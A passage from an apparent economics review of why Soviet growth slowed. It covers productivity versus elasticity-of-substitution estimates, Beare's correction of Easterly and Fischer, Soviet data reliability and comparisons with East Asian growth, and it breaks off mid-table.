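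The stand-in is the weakest part of the argument. Matching two countries to six dates is easy, especially when the figures are rough guesses and all three economies start at the same assumed $400 a head. Vinokurov and Guryanov chose remote dates so that they could not adjust the weights to fit the period they were studying. But agreement in the distant past is a poor guide to the 1960s, when Japan was growing faster than almost any other country. The close match just after 1945 may also be partly accidental, because the war had devastated both Japan and the Soviet Union.

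The estimate also depends on the years included. The preferred figure uses 1946–72. When Vinokurov and Guryanov apply the same kind of equation to 1958–67 or 1953–72, the loss shrinks to about 4 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An alternative equation gives much larger losses for the same years. Vinokurov and Guryanov rule out the grain crisis of 1963 as the cause because the gap did not close when harvests recovered. But the gap kept growing after central planning ended, as they acknowledge, so the end of decentralization cannot explain all of it.

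Their break comes ten years before Harrison's, but the two results are compatible. Harrison compared Soviet growth with its own past, while Vinokurov and Guryanov compared it with two other countries. The Soviet Union could have fallen behind Japan from 1963 without slowing much itself. Their main estimates also stop in 1972, so they could not have shown a break in 1973.

Industry-level data give some support to both dates. Saito and Nishimiya (1985), in *Structural Change in the Soviet Economy During the 1970s*, estimated production functions for separate branches of the Soviet economy from 1950 to 1979. Technical progress slowed around 1960, mainly in industries that made investment goods, and again around 1975 in most branches. The date of the first slowdown varied by branch, from about 1955 to 1962, which is hard to reconcile with a single decision at the end of 1962. Technical progress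 sped up around 1968 in electric power, forest products, chemicals and machinery. The 1965 reform may have helped for a while, though the timing is the only evidence for this.

The second slowdown was the broader of the two, and in most branches it brought technical progress close to zero or below. Saito and Nishimiya concluded that it was the main cause of the low growth of the late 1970s. But they used Cobb-Douglas functions, which can make falling returns to capital look like slower technical progress.

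## Whether the data can separate falling productivity from hard substitution

Saito and Nishimiya's estimates share a problem with most work on Soviet growth. Slower technical progress and falling returns to capital both make output grow more slowly as capital outgrows labor, so the two are hard to tell apart. Economists have tried to separate them since 1970, using the same few decades of figures on output, capital and labor. The best-known attempt contained a mistake that nobody seems to have pointed out in print for thirteen years.

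### Two explanations for one set of figures

In a hypothetical economy, capital per worker grows by 5 percent a year for four decades. TFP grows by a steady 1 percent a year, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.4, and capital's share of income starts at 0.76. Because σ is below 1, capital's share falls as capital accumulates. Output per worker grows each year by 1 percent plus capital's share times 5 percent.

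An economist who sees only output, capital and labor might assume Cobb-Douglas with a fixed capital share of 0.4, subtract 0.4 × 5 = 2 points in every decade, and count the rest as TFP growth.

| Decade | Capital's share | Output per worker (% a year) | True TFP growth (% a year) | TFP growth under Cobb-Douglas (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Second | 0.60 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
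| Third | 0.41 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both calculations match output exactly, but the Cobb-Douglas one shows a collapse in productivity growth that never happened. Conversely, if productivity growth really had fallen from 2.8 to 0.2 percent, an economist using the CES formula could wrongly find steady productivity growth and a σ of 0.4.

The two explanations would predict different results if capital per worker stopped rising for a while. Diminishing returns depend on how much capital each worker has, so under hard substitution capital's share would stop falling, while a slowdown in technology would continue. The Soviet figures contain no such period between 1950 and 1987. Capital per worker grew by at least 4 percent a year in every decade.

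A formula by the economist Richard Nelson, which Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, discusses, shows where σ enters. With *s* for capital's share, it is approximately:

*growth of output = TFP growth + (1−s) × labor growth + s × capital growth − ½ × s × (1−s) × (1/σ − 1) × (capital growth − labor growth)²*

Only the last term contains σ, and when σ is below 1, that term lowers growth, as slower technical progress would. The effect is tiny in any single year. American capital outgrew labor by about 3 points a year between 1947 and 1960, and with a capital share of one-third, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 takes 0.01 points off yearly growth. In the Soviet Union in the 1950s the gap was 7.4 points, which raises the effect to about 0.06 points. The effect becomes large only over decades, as capital's share falls. Economists therefore have to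 estimate σ from the gradual slowdown in growth over the whole period, which slower technical progress would also produce.

### What income figures would add

If Soviet accounts had recorded capital's income, economists could have used its actual share in each year to calculate TFP growth without knowing σ, the elasticity of substitution. *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications* explains that there were no markets to produce such figures, so researchers have to fit the production function to quantities alone.

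Income figures would still not reveal σ itself, because technical progress can be biased toward one input instead of neutral between them. Capital's share then changes for two reasons at once:

*yearly change in s = −(1/σ − 1) × s × (1−s) × (growth of capital per worker − b)*

Here *b* is how much faster labor's efficiency grows than capital's. Suppose capital's share falls from 0.40 to 0.30 over a decade in which capital per worker grows by 5 percent a year. These figures fit equally well with a σ of about 0.53 if progress is neutral (*b* = 0), 0.40 if labor's efficiency grows 2 percentage points a year faster than capital's, or 0.61 if capital's efficiency grows 2 points faster.

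Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved a general version of this in 1978. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, quote their result that the data for a single economy are consistent with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias", even if a researcher observes every price and income. Only an assumption about the form of technical progress can narrow the possibilities.

Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity growth and the transition to market in China and Russia*, shows that a researcher who lets the efficiencies of capital and labor both vary freely will always get a perfect fit and learn nothing about σ. If output, capital and labor are index numbers that equal 1 in the same base year, the researcher can set the efficiency of capital to *Y/K* and the efficiency of labor to *Y/L*. Capital times its efficiency is then *Y*, and so is labor times its efficiency. The CES formula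 averages the two, so it returns *Y* whatever the value of σ.

The usual way around this is to assume that the two efficiencies change smoothly and to estimate the production function together with equations for wages and the return on capital. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tried this on simulated data with a known σ and found that it worked better than estimating a single equation.

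Results on real data are mixed. In *Normalized CES Supply Systems*, Stewart estimated σ at about 0.55 from American data for 1953–98. Assuming constant rates of progress for both inputs raised the best-fitting value to 0.998, which Stewart attributes to the equations breaking down near 1. Stewart and Li used Canadian accounts for 1961–2012, which a single agency had compiled using consistent definitions, but still could not determine either σ or the bias. Economists studying the Soviet Union have fewer years of data, less reliable figures and no equations for wages or returns.

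### The error in Easterly and Fischer's estimates

In 2008 the econometrician Brendan Beare checked Easterly and Fischer's finding of a low σ with steady TFP growth and traced much of it to how they had specified the trend in technology.

The formula gave each decade its own rate of technological growth but counted every rate from 1950. Suppose technology really improved by 3 percent a year in the 1950s and 1 percent a year in the 1960s. Ignoring compounding, it would be 30 percent above its 1950 level after ten years and 31 percent above it after eleven. The formula instead applied the 1960s rate to all eleven years, which puts technology only 11 percent above its 1950 level and implies that it fell by about 19 points in a single year.

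Soviet output never fell like that, so the closest-fitting estimates had almost the same rate of technical progress in every decade. With that rate nearly constant, only a low σ could explain the slowdown within the equation.

Beare let technology in each decade grow from the level it had reached at the end of the previous one. The table compares the results for the CIA's data with the Cobb-Douglas calculation from the same period. TFP growth is in percent a year.

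| Estimate | σ | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly and Fischer, 1995 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Beare's correction | 0.75 | 2.90 | 1.35 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| Cobb-Douglas, capital share of 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

In the corrected estimate, TFP growth falls by 3.0 points between the 1950s and the 1980s, almost exactly as much as under Cobb-Douglas. That is about two-thirds of the 4.4-point fall in the growth of output per worker.

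The estimate of 0.75 for σ is too uncertain to establish its value. The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate could be off by chance, became much larger after the correction. Beare had 38 yearly observations from which to estimate σ, capital's weight and four growth rates. Because neighboring years tend to resemble each other, these observations contain less information than 38 independent ones would. Different data sets also gave very different answers. Beare concluded that technical progress had probably slowed but that economists could say "almost nothing" about σ or capital's share.

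Beare's correction removes much of the evidence for a low σ but provides very little for a high one. Beare counted 41 publications that cited the 1995 article. None noted the error, and many repeated the claim of a low σ. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on Soviet productivity, quotes an essay that made the opposite mistake. It took the correction as evidence that the Soviet Union could replace workers with machines much more easily than scholars had believed.

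Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism and admitted a "careless error". They disputed only that their equation had produced wild jumps, arguing that its main fault was to push the decades' growth rates toward equality. They then re-estimated the formula with a smooth trend, in which the rate of technical progress changes by the same amount every year. In the new estimate, TFP growth fell over the period, but σ was still only 0.49. They maintained that a low σ had doomed the Soviet strategy of growth through capital accumulation.

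The smooth trend takes two numbers to describe instead of four, which leaves more of the data for estimating σ, but it is also the kind of slowdown hardest to distinguish from diminishing returns. In the invented economy above, where technical progress never slowed, growth fell by 0.8 or 0.9 points every decade, and a smooth slowing trend would match that almost perfectly. The estimate of 0.49 therefore depends on small irregularities in the growth of Soviet capital and on whether the figures are accurate enough to show them. It deserves little more confidence than Beare's 0.75.

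### Changing the units and changing the data

Normalization means setting every series to 1 in a base year, so that *α* equals capital's share in that year. When Saul rescaled only labor in the CIA's data, the estimate of σ rose from 0.37 to 0.40. In principle, rescaling should not affect σ, because it multiplies every year's figure by the same number and leaves growth rates unchanged. The small difference probably arose because many combinations of values fit the data almost equally well, and the computer stopped at a slightly different one.

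Saul then replaced the CIA's output and labor series with those of the Conference Board, an American business research organization, and kept the CIA's capital series. The estimate of σ rose to 0.69. Unlike rescaling, replacing the series changes the growth rates used to estimate σ. The estimate depends on how much the growth of output per worker slows as capital per worker rises, and fairly small revisions to the data can change the measured slowdown a great deal.

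Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, are sensitive to revisions in the growth data. In a rough calculation with Easterly and Fischer's growth rates, constant TFP growth of 1.1 percent a year implies that capital's share fell from 0.64 in the 1950s to 0.08 in the 1980s, and that σ is about 0.34. If output per worker had grown half a point a year faster in the 1980s, the share would have fallen only to 0.20, and σ would be 0.44. If growth had also been one point slower in the 1950s, σ would be 0.53. Published estimates of growth in the 1950s differ by more than two points, so revisions of this size are quite possible.

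The estimate of 0.69 is not necessarily better than 0.37. Saul seems to have kept the original trends with their jumps, which would explain why TFP growth again hardly varies between decades, at 0.07 to 0.34 percent a year. The exercise shows how much the estimate of σ depends on the choice of series, even when the equation stays the same.

Studies of market economies have the same problem. In a 1967 review of such studies, Nerlove found that slight changes in the period or the definitions often led to drastically different estimates of σ, and that most of the differences followed little pattern.

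### Other estimates

Bleaney (1991), in *Explaining Economic Growth in the Soviet Union, 1950-86*, estimated Cobb-Douglas and CES production functions, and others in which σ can vary. In the Cobb-Douglas estimates, TFP growth declined steadily and turned negative between 1970 and 1980. Two series that both rise for decades can look related without any lasting connection, so Bleaney also tested whether output tended to return to the level the formula predicted after a good or bad year, and whether the estimates were stable over time. The results cast doubt on every production function estimated from Soviet data.

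Bairam found a falling σ for the whole economy, but later found that most branches of industry fitted Cobb-Douglas, and the two results are hard to reconcile. An equation that lets σ change over time is particularly hard to interpret, because almost anything that made the economy work progressively worse could appear as harder substitution.

According to Nintil, Robert Whitesell also could not separate the two explanations when he estimated production functions for Soviet industry in 1985. He concluded that the main cause of the slowdown was falling productivity growth, diminishing returns to capital or both, rather than slower input growth.

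Economy-wide or industry-wide data sometimes can't settle even a fairly simple question. Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, tested whether machinery imported from the West raised Soviet industrial output by more than other capital did between 1960 and 1975, and found no significant difference. Western machines may have been no more productive in Soviet factories, but Weitzman noted that any influence of Western technology was very difficult to detect in such data.

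Nakamura's *Productivity versus elasticity* (2015) is a more recent attempt. It applies two new methods, which need little data, to historical Soviet figures. Both methods use the normalized CES function, and Nakamura explains versions of them in a talk from the same year. The first extends ordinary growth accounting. It multiplies this year's capital and labor by the previous year's output per unit of capital and per worker, then uses the CES formula to combine the results into a prediction of output. TFP growth is the percentage by which actual output exceeds the prediction. The researcher can repeat the calculation for any plausible σ.

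The version of the calculation Nakamura presented uses the same capital share every year, so σ makes little difference to the result. It yields falling TFP growth whenever Cobb-Douglas with that share does, so it is weak evidence against a low σ.

The second method estimates σ directly. It lets the efficiency of capital and of labor drift, but assumes that each stays close to its value the year before. Without that assumption, σ could not be estimated.

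Nakamura found a σ of about 0.25 and a downward trend in productivity growth, and thought it reasonable to attribute the slowdown to both, but concluded that the results neither supported nor rejected the view that low substitution and over-investment, rather than falling productivity growth, were the cause. A low σ may not mean much, because normalized CES functions tend to give low values everywhere, with an average of 0.34 for advanced OECD economies and around 0.2 for Japan and Finland. Capital usually grows faster than labor and sometimes faster than output, and a low σ lets the formula discount the extra capital. Stewart and Li cite a survey that puts most of the evidence, much of it American, between 0.4 and 0.6. A Soviet σ of 0.25 or 0.4 would therefore not be clearly abnormal.

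Estimates of σ could also be too high. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) found that wrongly assuming neutral technical progress tends to bias estimates of σ toward 1. Most estimates for the Soviet economy assume neutral progress, and Kukić's finding that labor efficiency rose while capital efficiency fell suggests that the assumption is wrong.

Productivity growth probably slowed. Beare's correction, Easterly and Fischer's reply and Nakamura's estimates all show a decline even though they allow σ to be below 1. Bergson's calculations with a σ of 0.5 still show some decline, and the abrupt drop that Harrison found around 1973 is easier to explain by falling productivity growth than by gradually diminishing returns. It is much less certain how much of the slowdown falling productivity growth caused. Estimates of σ range from about 0.25 to 1, and over that range falling TFP growth can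 account for anywhere from a small part of the slowdown to about two-thirds of it.

### Labor-saving innovation and the return to capital

The two causes may also be harder to separate in reality than in an equation. If technical progress raises the efficiency of labor, the return on capital depends on capital per effective worker, which is capital divided by the product of the number of workers and their efficiency.

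In the tailors' workshop with σ at 0.4, ten tailors with ten machines gain nearly 4 shirts a day from one more machine. With twenty machines, they gain only about 1. If a better design then lets each tailor do the work of two, the workshop again has one machine per effective tailor. It produces 200 shirts a day, and another machine again adds nearly 4. The better design restores the return on capital without changing σ.

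An economy with σ well below 1 can therefore keep adding capital without falling returns, as long as labor efficiency grows as fast as capital per worker. Stewart discusses a related theorem, published by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa in 1961, that an economy can grow steadily in the long run only if technical progress raises the efficiency of labor.

For the Soviet Union this would have meant raising labor efficiency by 4 to 7 percent a year, far faster than any estimate of technical progress above. Returns on capital fell because capital grew faster than labor efficiency. Very heavy investment and weak labor-saving innovation widened that gap, and a low σ made returns fall more sharply in response. This makes Kontorovich's complaint that new Soviet equipment saved too little labor more precise.

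Kukić's results complicate this explanation. If Soviet labor efficiency grew strongly and moved closer to the American level, a lack of labor-saving innovation was not the main problem, and capital lost value mostly because buildings stood idle or unfinished. But the theorem of Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez also applies to this finding, because splitting progress between labor and capital requires an assumption about σ. Records of how many workers each new plant needed and how many hours its machines ran would be better evidence than another production function.

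## How reliable the Soviet figures are

Growth accounting and production functions both start from figures for output, capital and labor. Most Soviet figures began as reports from enterprises whose managers earned bonuses for high output. Ofer reports that most Western scholars do not think the planners kept a second, secret set of books, because the planners needed the published figures to run the economy. But official definitions and price indexes made the results look better than they were, so Western economists recalculated output. They corrected the capital figures much less, although those figures strongly affect how much growth is attributed to inputs and how much to productivity.

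### Three estimates of output growth

The official measure of output was net material product, the value at official prices of the goods an economy produces, minus the capital it uses up. It left out most services, which Marxist doctrine treated as unproductive. According to *Lost in Recalculation*, an article from HSE, a Moscow university, the omissions included much of government and defense.

The CIA built its estimates on Bergson's research. It combined Soviet figures for physical output, such as tons of steel, with prices adjusted to reflect costs by removing sales taxes and adding subsidies. Physical figures are more trustworthy than ruble totals because planners used them to allocate materials. The CIA also counted services, so its totals are comparable with Western GNP.

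The Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin kept the official concept of net material product but recalculated its growth, because he thought the official figures hid inflation. Harrison compares the three series, in percent a year.

| Period | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
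| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The official growth rates, compounded from 1950 to 1987, imply that output rose almost elevenfold, while the CIA's rates and Khanin's both imply about fourfold. Much of the gap between the official and Western figures arises because the Soviet measure left out services that grew more slowly than industry. Ofer attributes about two-thirds of the gap for 1950–80 to this omission and the rest to price increases that the official index missed.

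Growth slows sharply in all three series, but at different times. In the CIA series, it holds steady through the 1960s and drops by 1.9 percentage points after 1970. Khanin's largest drops come around 1960 and 1975, with a fall of only 0.9 points in between, so 1970 is a much less obvious turning point. The official series shows growth speeding up in 1965–70, which made the 1965 reform look successful, but the other two show little change in those years.

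The choice of output series also changes the size of the productivity slowdown, because any error in output growth becomes an equal error in TFP growth. In Ofer's accounts, combined inputs grew by 4.1 percent a year in the 1950s and 2.5 percent in 1980–85. Subtracting these from the CIA rates in the table gives TFP growth of 1.1 and −0.7 percent. Khanin's rates give 3.1 and −1.9 percent, a fall almost three times as large. The comparison is rough because Khanin's output figures leave out services and the input figures include them.

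### New products and hidden inflation

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pumps a year and sells them for 100 rubles each. It switches to making the same number of a new model that does 5 percent more work, and persuades the state to set the price at 130 rubles. Real output has grown by 5 percent, but recorded output rises by 30 percent, because Soviet statisticians entered new products in their constant-price series at the price they first sold for. The price index shows no inflation, because the price of the old pump never changed.

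If a tenth of all products went through such a change each year, official annual growth would be 2.5 percentage points too high. Ofer says the problem was worst in machinery, where the output of individual machines grew much more slowly than the official total.

A few Western economists defended the official figures, arguing that higher prices reflected better quality. One of them, William Lee, put growth at 7.7 percent a year for 1955–75. Most specialists rejected this view, but counting physical units can produce the opposite error and understate growth. If a factory makes 1,000 pumps in each of two years and the second year's pumps are 5 percent better, a count of pumps misses the improvement. Harrison notes that, by modern standards for handling new products, the higher growth estimates may sometimes be more reliable.

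### Which year's prices to use

Measured growth in the 1930s also depends on which year's prices economists use to add up different goods. Suppose an economy makes 100 tons of grain and 10 tractors in 1928, when a tractor costs as much as 10 tons of grain. By 1937 it makes 110 tons of grain and 40 tractors, and mass production has cut the price of a tractor to 2 tons of grain.

| Prices used | Output in 1928 (tons of grain) | Output in 1937 (tons of grain) | Growth (% a year) |
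|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 | 110 + 40 × 10 = 510 | 11.0 |
| 1937 | 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 | 110 + 40 × 2 = 190 | 5.2 |

Early prices give a large weight to the goods whose output grew fastest, because those goods were still scarce and expensive. Bergson estimated that from 1928 to 1937 the Soviet economy grew 11.4 percent a year in early prices and 4.9 percent in late ones. The official figure was 16.7 percent. Economic theory gives no reason to prefer either base year. The geometric mean of Bergson's two estimates, a common compromise, is about 8 percent.

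Using the 11.4 percent figure would raise average growth for 1928–85 from 4.2 to 5.2 percent a year and make the later slowdown look steeper. It would have less effect on TFP growth in the 1930s, because machines were also a large part of the capital stock, so capital would grow faster in early prices too. Relative prices changed less after 1940, so the choice of base year matters much less for that period.

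### Did Western economists overrate the Soviet economy?

After the Soviet collapse, critics accused the CIA and academic economists of missing the decline. US Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the CIA, claimed that it had put the Soviet economy at about three times its real size and greatly overestimated its growth.

Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, finds little support for the charge about growth. In the late 1950s the CIA expected the Soviet Union to gain quickly on the United States. But in January 1964 it reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests, and in 1966 its leading expert on the subject called the slowdown "a now well-known story". Trachtenberg thinks the CIA's estimates of the economy's size were probably too high, but nowhere near three or four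 times too high.

The size of the Soviet economy is much harder to measure than its growth. Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per head in the 1980s that range from 12 to 57 percent of the American level. Most of the variation comes from how much economists marked down Soviet goods for poor quality, limited variety and shortages. Harrison adds that some critics trusted low figures simply because they were low.

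An error in the estimated size of the Soviet economy need not affect the growth rate. If output was always half the CIA's estimate, it grew at the rate the CIA estimated, but if the quality gap was widening, it grew more slowly. Size matters for the argument about copying foreign technology, because a smaller Soviet economy would have had even more left to copy in 1970.

### The official capital figures

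Western economists usually took Soviet capital growth straight from the official statistical yearbook. Ofer explains that they trusted it because Soviet statisticians had carried out two censuses of capital, in 1959–60 and the early 1970s, and valued new investment at special prices that agencies monitored to prevent hidden increases. The British economists Alec Nove, Peter Wiles and Philip Hanson doubted the figures, and Nove and Wiles wondered whether all the recent growth in investment was price increases. Bergson replied that critics were confusing inflation with the rising real cost of adding capacity. A deeper mine costs more for each ton of coal, for example, but the extra digging is real investment. Ofer considered the dispute unsettled.

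In Easterly and Fischer's figures, Soviet capital per worker grew by 5 percent a year in the 1970s and TFP by 0.1 percent. If 2 of those 5 points were hidden inflation, capital deepening added 1.2 points to growth instead of 2.0, and TFP grew by 0.9 percent. An error of the same size in every decade would raise TFP growth by 0.8 points throughout and leave the productivity slowdown unchanged. If the error grew over time, productivity slowed less than economists thought and capital growth slowed more.

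### New capital figures for Russia

*Accounting for Russia's growth in 1961-2012* (Voskoboynikov, 2016) uses newly found statistics to recalculate capital in Russian industry. Capital grew more slowly before 1991 than the official figures showed, mainly because those figures missed many of the buildings and machines that enterprises scrapped. For example, if a factory with 1,000 machines buys 80 and scraps 50, its stock grows by 3 percent. If it records only 20 of the scrapped machines, its stock appears to grow by 6 percent.

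This also weakens some of the evidence that Soviet planners neglected replacement. The low scrapping rates and rising equipment ages that Popov reports probably depend on similar records, so some of the old machines may have existed only on paper.

In the new figures, productivity growth contributed 2.4 percentage points of the 5.5 percent yearly growth of Russian industry in 1961–73, and 1.0 point in 1985–90, which suggests that it slowed but did not stop. Voskoboynikov concludes that Russia alternated between extensive and intensive growth both before and after the end of planning.

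In the 2021 version, which covers the whole Russian economy, Voskoboynikov finds that TFP was the main source of growth in output per worker both under planning and afterwards. This contradicts previous studies. But Russia had only about half of the Soviet population, and labor grew fastest in Central Asia, so the result may not hold for the Soviet Union as a whole.

Voskoboynikov also measures capital services, the use that an economy gets from its capital each year. If capital has to earn a 10 percent return on top of its wear and tear, a machine that costs 100 rubles and lasts 10 years must provide about 20 rubles of services a year, while a building that costs the same and lasts 50 years must provide only 12. In Russian industry before 1991, buildings and other structures grew faster than machinery, which lowered the quality of the capital stock and slowed growth in output per worker.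 Kukić similarly finds that structures drove the decline in Soviet capital efficiency.

### Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland

Vonyó and Klein found much larger errors in the capital figures of three smaller planned economies. They estimated construction from the supply of building materials. For the years up to the mid-1960s, they estimated investment in equipment from machinery production and net imports. For later years, they took the part of national output that neither households nor government services consumed and subtracted defense and research. They calculated each year's capital stock by adding new investment to the previous year's stock and subtracting depreciation. They also adjusted employment for changes in the official working week and, in 1989, for strikes.

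The table shows their growth rates for the 1980s, in percent per year. The TFP column for official inputs uses their capital share of 0.4 with the official capital and employment figures.

| | Czechoslovakia | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Capital, official | 4.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Capital, revised | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Employment | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Hours worked | 0.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
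| TFP with official inputs | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| TFP with revised inputs | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With the official input figures, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland seem to have accumulated capital while total factor productivity (TFP) fell, which is the usual account of how planned economies failed. With the revised figures, TFP kept growing in all three, whether capital's share is 0.3 or 0.5. In Hungary and Poland, TFP grew about as fast in the 1980s as in the 1970s, so weaker growth of capital and labor accounts for essentially all of the slowdown between those decades. In Czechoslovakia, weaker input growth accounts for about 0.7 points of the 1.2-point slowdown.

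Productivity still helps explain the earlier slowdown. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, TFP growth fell from 2.8 to 1.0 percent in Czechoslovakia, from 2.4 to 1.2 percent in Hungary, and from 3.0 to 1.2 percent in Poland.

Vonyó and Klein blame the fall in investment on higher oil prices and foreign debt. After 1975 the Soviet Union charged its allies oil prices that followed the world market with a delay, and around 1980 Western interest rates rose. Governments cut imports and borrowing but tried to protect consumption and housing, so they cut investment in machinery most. Polish investment in equipment fell by more than half between 1975 and 1989.

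Any errors in the figures for consumption, defense or research carry over directly into the later investment figures. The official working week may also overstate the fall in hours, since people could use their free time for unofficial work. If some of that work added to measured GDP, actual TFP growth was lower than the table shows.

### What this means for the Soviet slowdown

The cause that Vonyó and Klein identify does not apply to the Soviet Union, which exported oil, gained from the higher prices, and kept investing heavily in the 1980s.

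The Soviet figures may contain the same error as the official figures of the three smaller countries, all of which overstated capital growth by more in the 1980s than in the 1970s. Suppose the Soviet figures for capital growth were accurate for the 1950s but 2.5 points too high for 1980–85, the size of the Czechoslovak error. With Bergson's weight of 0.33 on capital, combined Soviet inputs then grew by 1.7 percent a year in 1980–85 instead of 2.5 percent, and TFP grew by 0.3 percent a year instead of falling by 0.5 percent. Slower input growth would account for most of the fall in GNP growth after the 1950s (2.4 of 3.7 points) instead of less than half (1.6 points).

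Judging by Voskoboynikov's work, the Soviet capital figures probably contain an error, but this calculation also assumes that the error grew over time. Even with the correction, Soviet capital would have grown by 3.8 percent a year in the early 1980s, more than twice as fast as in any of the three smaller countries over the 1980s. So a shortage of investment like theirs cannot explain why Soviet growth was so slow.

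## Whether planning or heavy investment was to blame: comparisons with other countries

If heavy investment always ended in stagnation, market economies that invested heavily should have stagnated too. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built up capital much faster than output for decades, and none of them had central planning. In 1994 Easterly and Fischer suggested that Soviet-style stagnation might await other countries that had relied on extensive growth. East Asia's economic record since then provides a test.

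### Soviet growth relative to investment and schooling

Easterly and Fischer judged Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 using a cross-country regression, an equation fitted to data from many countries that predicts how fast each should have grown given its investment and its people's education. After allowing for these two factors, they found that Soviet growth was the worst in the world and that it got worse over time relative to other countries.

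That does not mean the Soviet economy grew more slowly than any other. If the equation predicts growth of 5 percent a year for a country with many factories and schools, and the country grows by 2.5 percent, it falls short by 2.5 points. A poor country that invests little, with a prediction of 1 percent and no growth, falls short by only 1 point. The prediction for the Soviet Union was high because it invested about as much as Japan and had an educated workforce.

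Starting the comparison in 1960 makes the Soviet Union look worse, because it leaves out the country's best decade. If the official figures overstated how much new capital the country was getting, they raised its predicted growth and made the shortfall look larger than it was. A regression also can't identify the cause of a shortfall, which could be anything the equation leaves out.

Easterly and Fischer also compared the Soviet republics with each other. Starting income, education, population growth and distortions between sectors explained the differences in growth among them well, as they do among countries elsewhere. This suggests that whatever held the Soviet Union back affected all the republics.

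### Capital and output in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The Soviet Union was not alone in relying heavily on capital. The table shows how fast the capital-output ratio, or capital per unit of yearly output, grew in each economy. Popov reproduces the figures from Easterly and Fischer. The TFP growth estimates assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. The ranges for the Asian economies cover several periods that start between 1950 and 1965 and end between 1985 and 1990.

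| Economy | Growth of capital-output ratio (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950–59 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union, 1960–69 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Soviet Union, 1970–79 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Soviet Union, 1980–87 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Japan | 2.3 to 3.2 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| South Korea | 2.8 to 3.7 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Taiwan | 2.6 to 3.1 | 1.9 to 2.4 |

From 1950 to 1987, the Soviet capital-output ratio grew by an average of about 2.4 percent a year, at the low end of Japan's range and below South Korea's and Taiwan's. Soviet TFP growth averaged about 0.9 percent a year, roughly a third to a half of the Asian rates. Popov points out that Soviet growth in the 1950s looked much like East Asia's later growth but lasted one decade instead of three or four.

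### Krugman's prediction for East Asia

Krugman told the Soviet story mainly as a warning about East Asia. He relied on two sets of estimates, the more detailed of which came from Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994). Young grouped workers by sex, age and education, because better-educated workers usually produce more, and divided capital into five types.

Singapore had the most striking result. Between 1966 and 1990 its output grew by 8.5 percent a year, capital by 11.5 percent and labor, adjusted for education, by 5.7 percent. Capital's share of income was 0.53, so inputs alone should have produced growth of 0.53 × 11.5 + 0.47 × 5.7, or about 8.8 percent, which leaves TFP growth of −0.3 percent. The one-time changes that Krugman had in mind were increases in investment and education. The share of output invested rose from 11 percent in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984. More than half of the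 workers had no schooling in 1966, and two-thirds had a secondary education by 1990.

In the other three economies, Young found TFP growth of 1.6 to 2.3 percent a year, which was respectable but not unusual. TFP had grown 3.0 percent a year in France and 4.1 percent in Japan in the two decades before 1973, and 2.0 percent in Brazil from 1950 to 1980. Small choices in measurement also changed the results. Taiwan's national accounts included an assumed yearly rise in the productivity of government employees, and keeping it would have raised Young's estimate for Taiwan from 1.9 to 2.4 percent.

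The economists J. I. Kim and Lawrence Lau instead estimated a single production function for the four Asian economies and five rich countries together, so they did not have to assume that capital's share of income measures its contribution to output. They could not rule out that technical progress in the four had been zero. However, in a table of their results in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, technical progress accounts for 14 percent of growth in South Korea and 23 percent in Singapore, against 46 percent in Japan. For Singapore that is about 2 percentage points a year, whereas Young's estimate was slightly below zero.

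Krugman treated Japan separately because it had combined fast input growth with fast productivity growth. He predicted that the other economies would slow down rather than collapse, and would keep growing faster than the West for at least another decade.

### Estimating productivity from wages and returns

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, approached the question from the income side. All output becomes income for either workers or the owners of capital, so if wages and returns on capital are both rising, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs. In growth rates, with *s* for capital's share:

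*TFP growth = (1−s) × growth of real wages + s × growth of the real return on capital*

This method gives the same answer as ordinary growth accounting if all the figures are consistent, but for Singapore the two answers differed. Capital grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than output while its share of income stayed constant, so the return on capital should have fallen by about 3 percent a year and halved in 24 years. Hsieh found no such fall in interest rates or in returns on company shares.

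The table compares the results in percent a year. *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth* (Felipe and McCombie, 2023) reproduces Young's revised figures from 1995 and Hsieh's figures, which vary with the measure of returns.

| Economy | Young, 1994 | Young, 1995 | Hsieh, 2002 |
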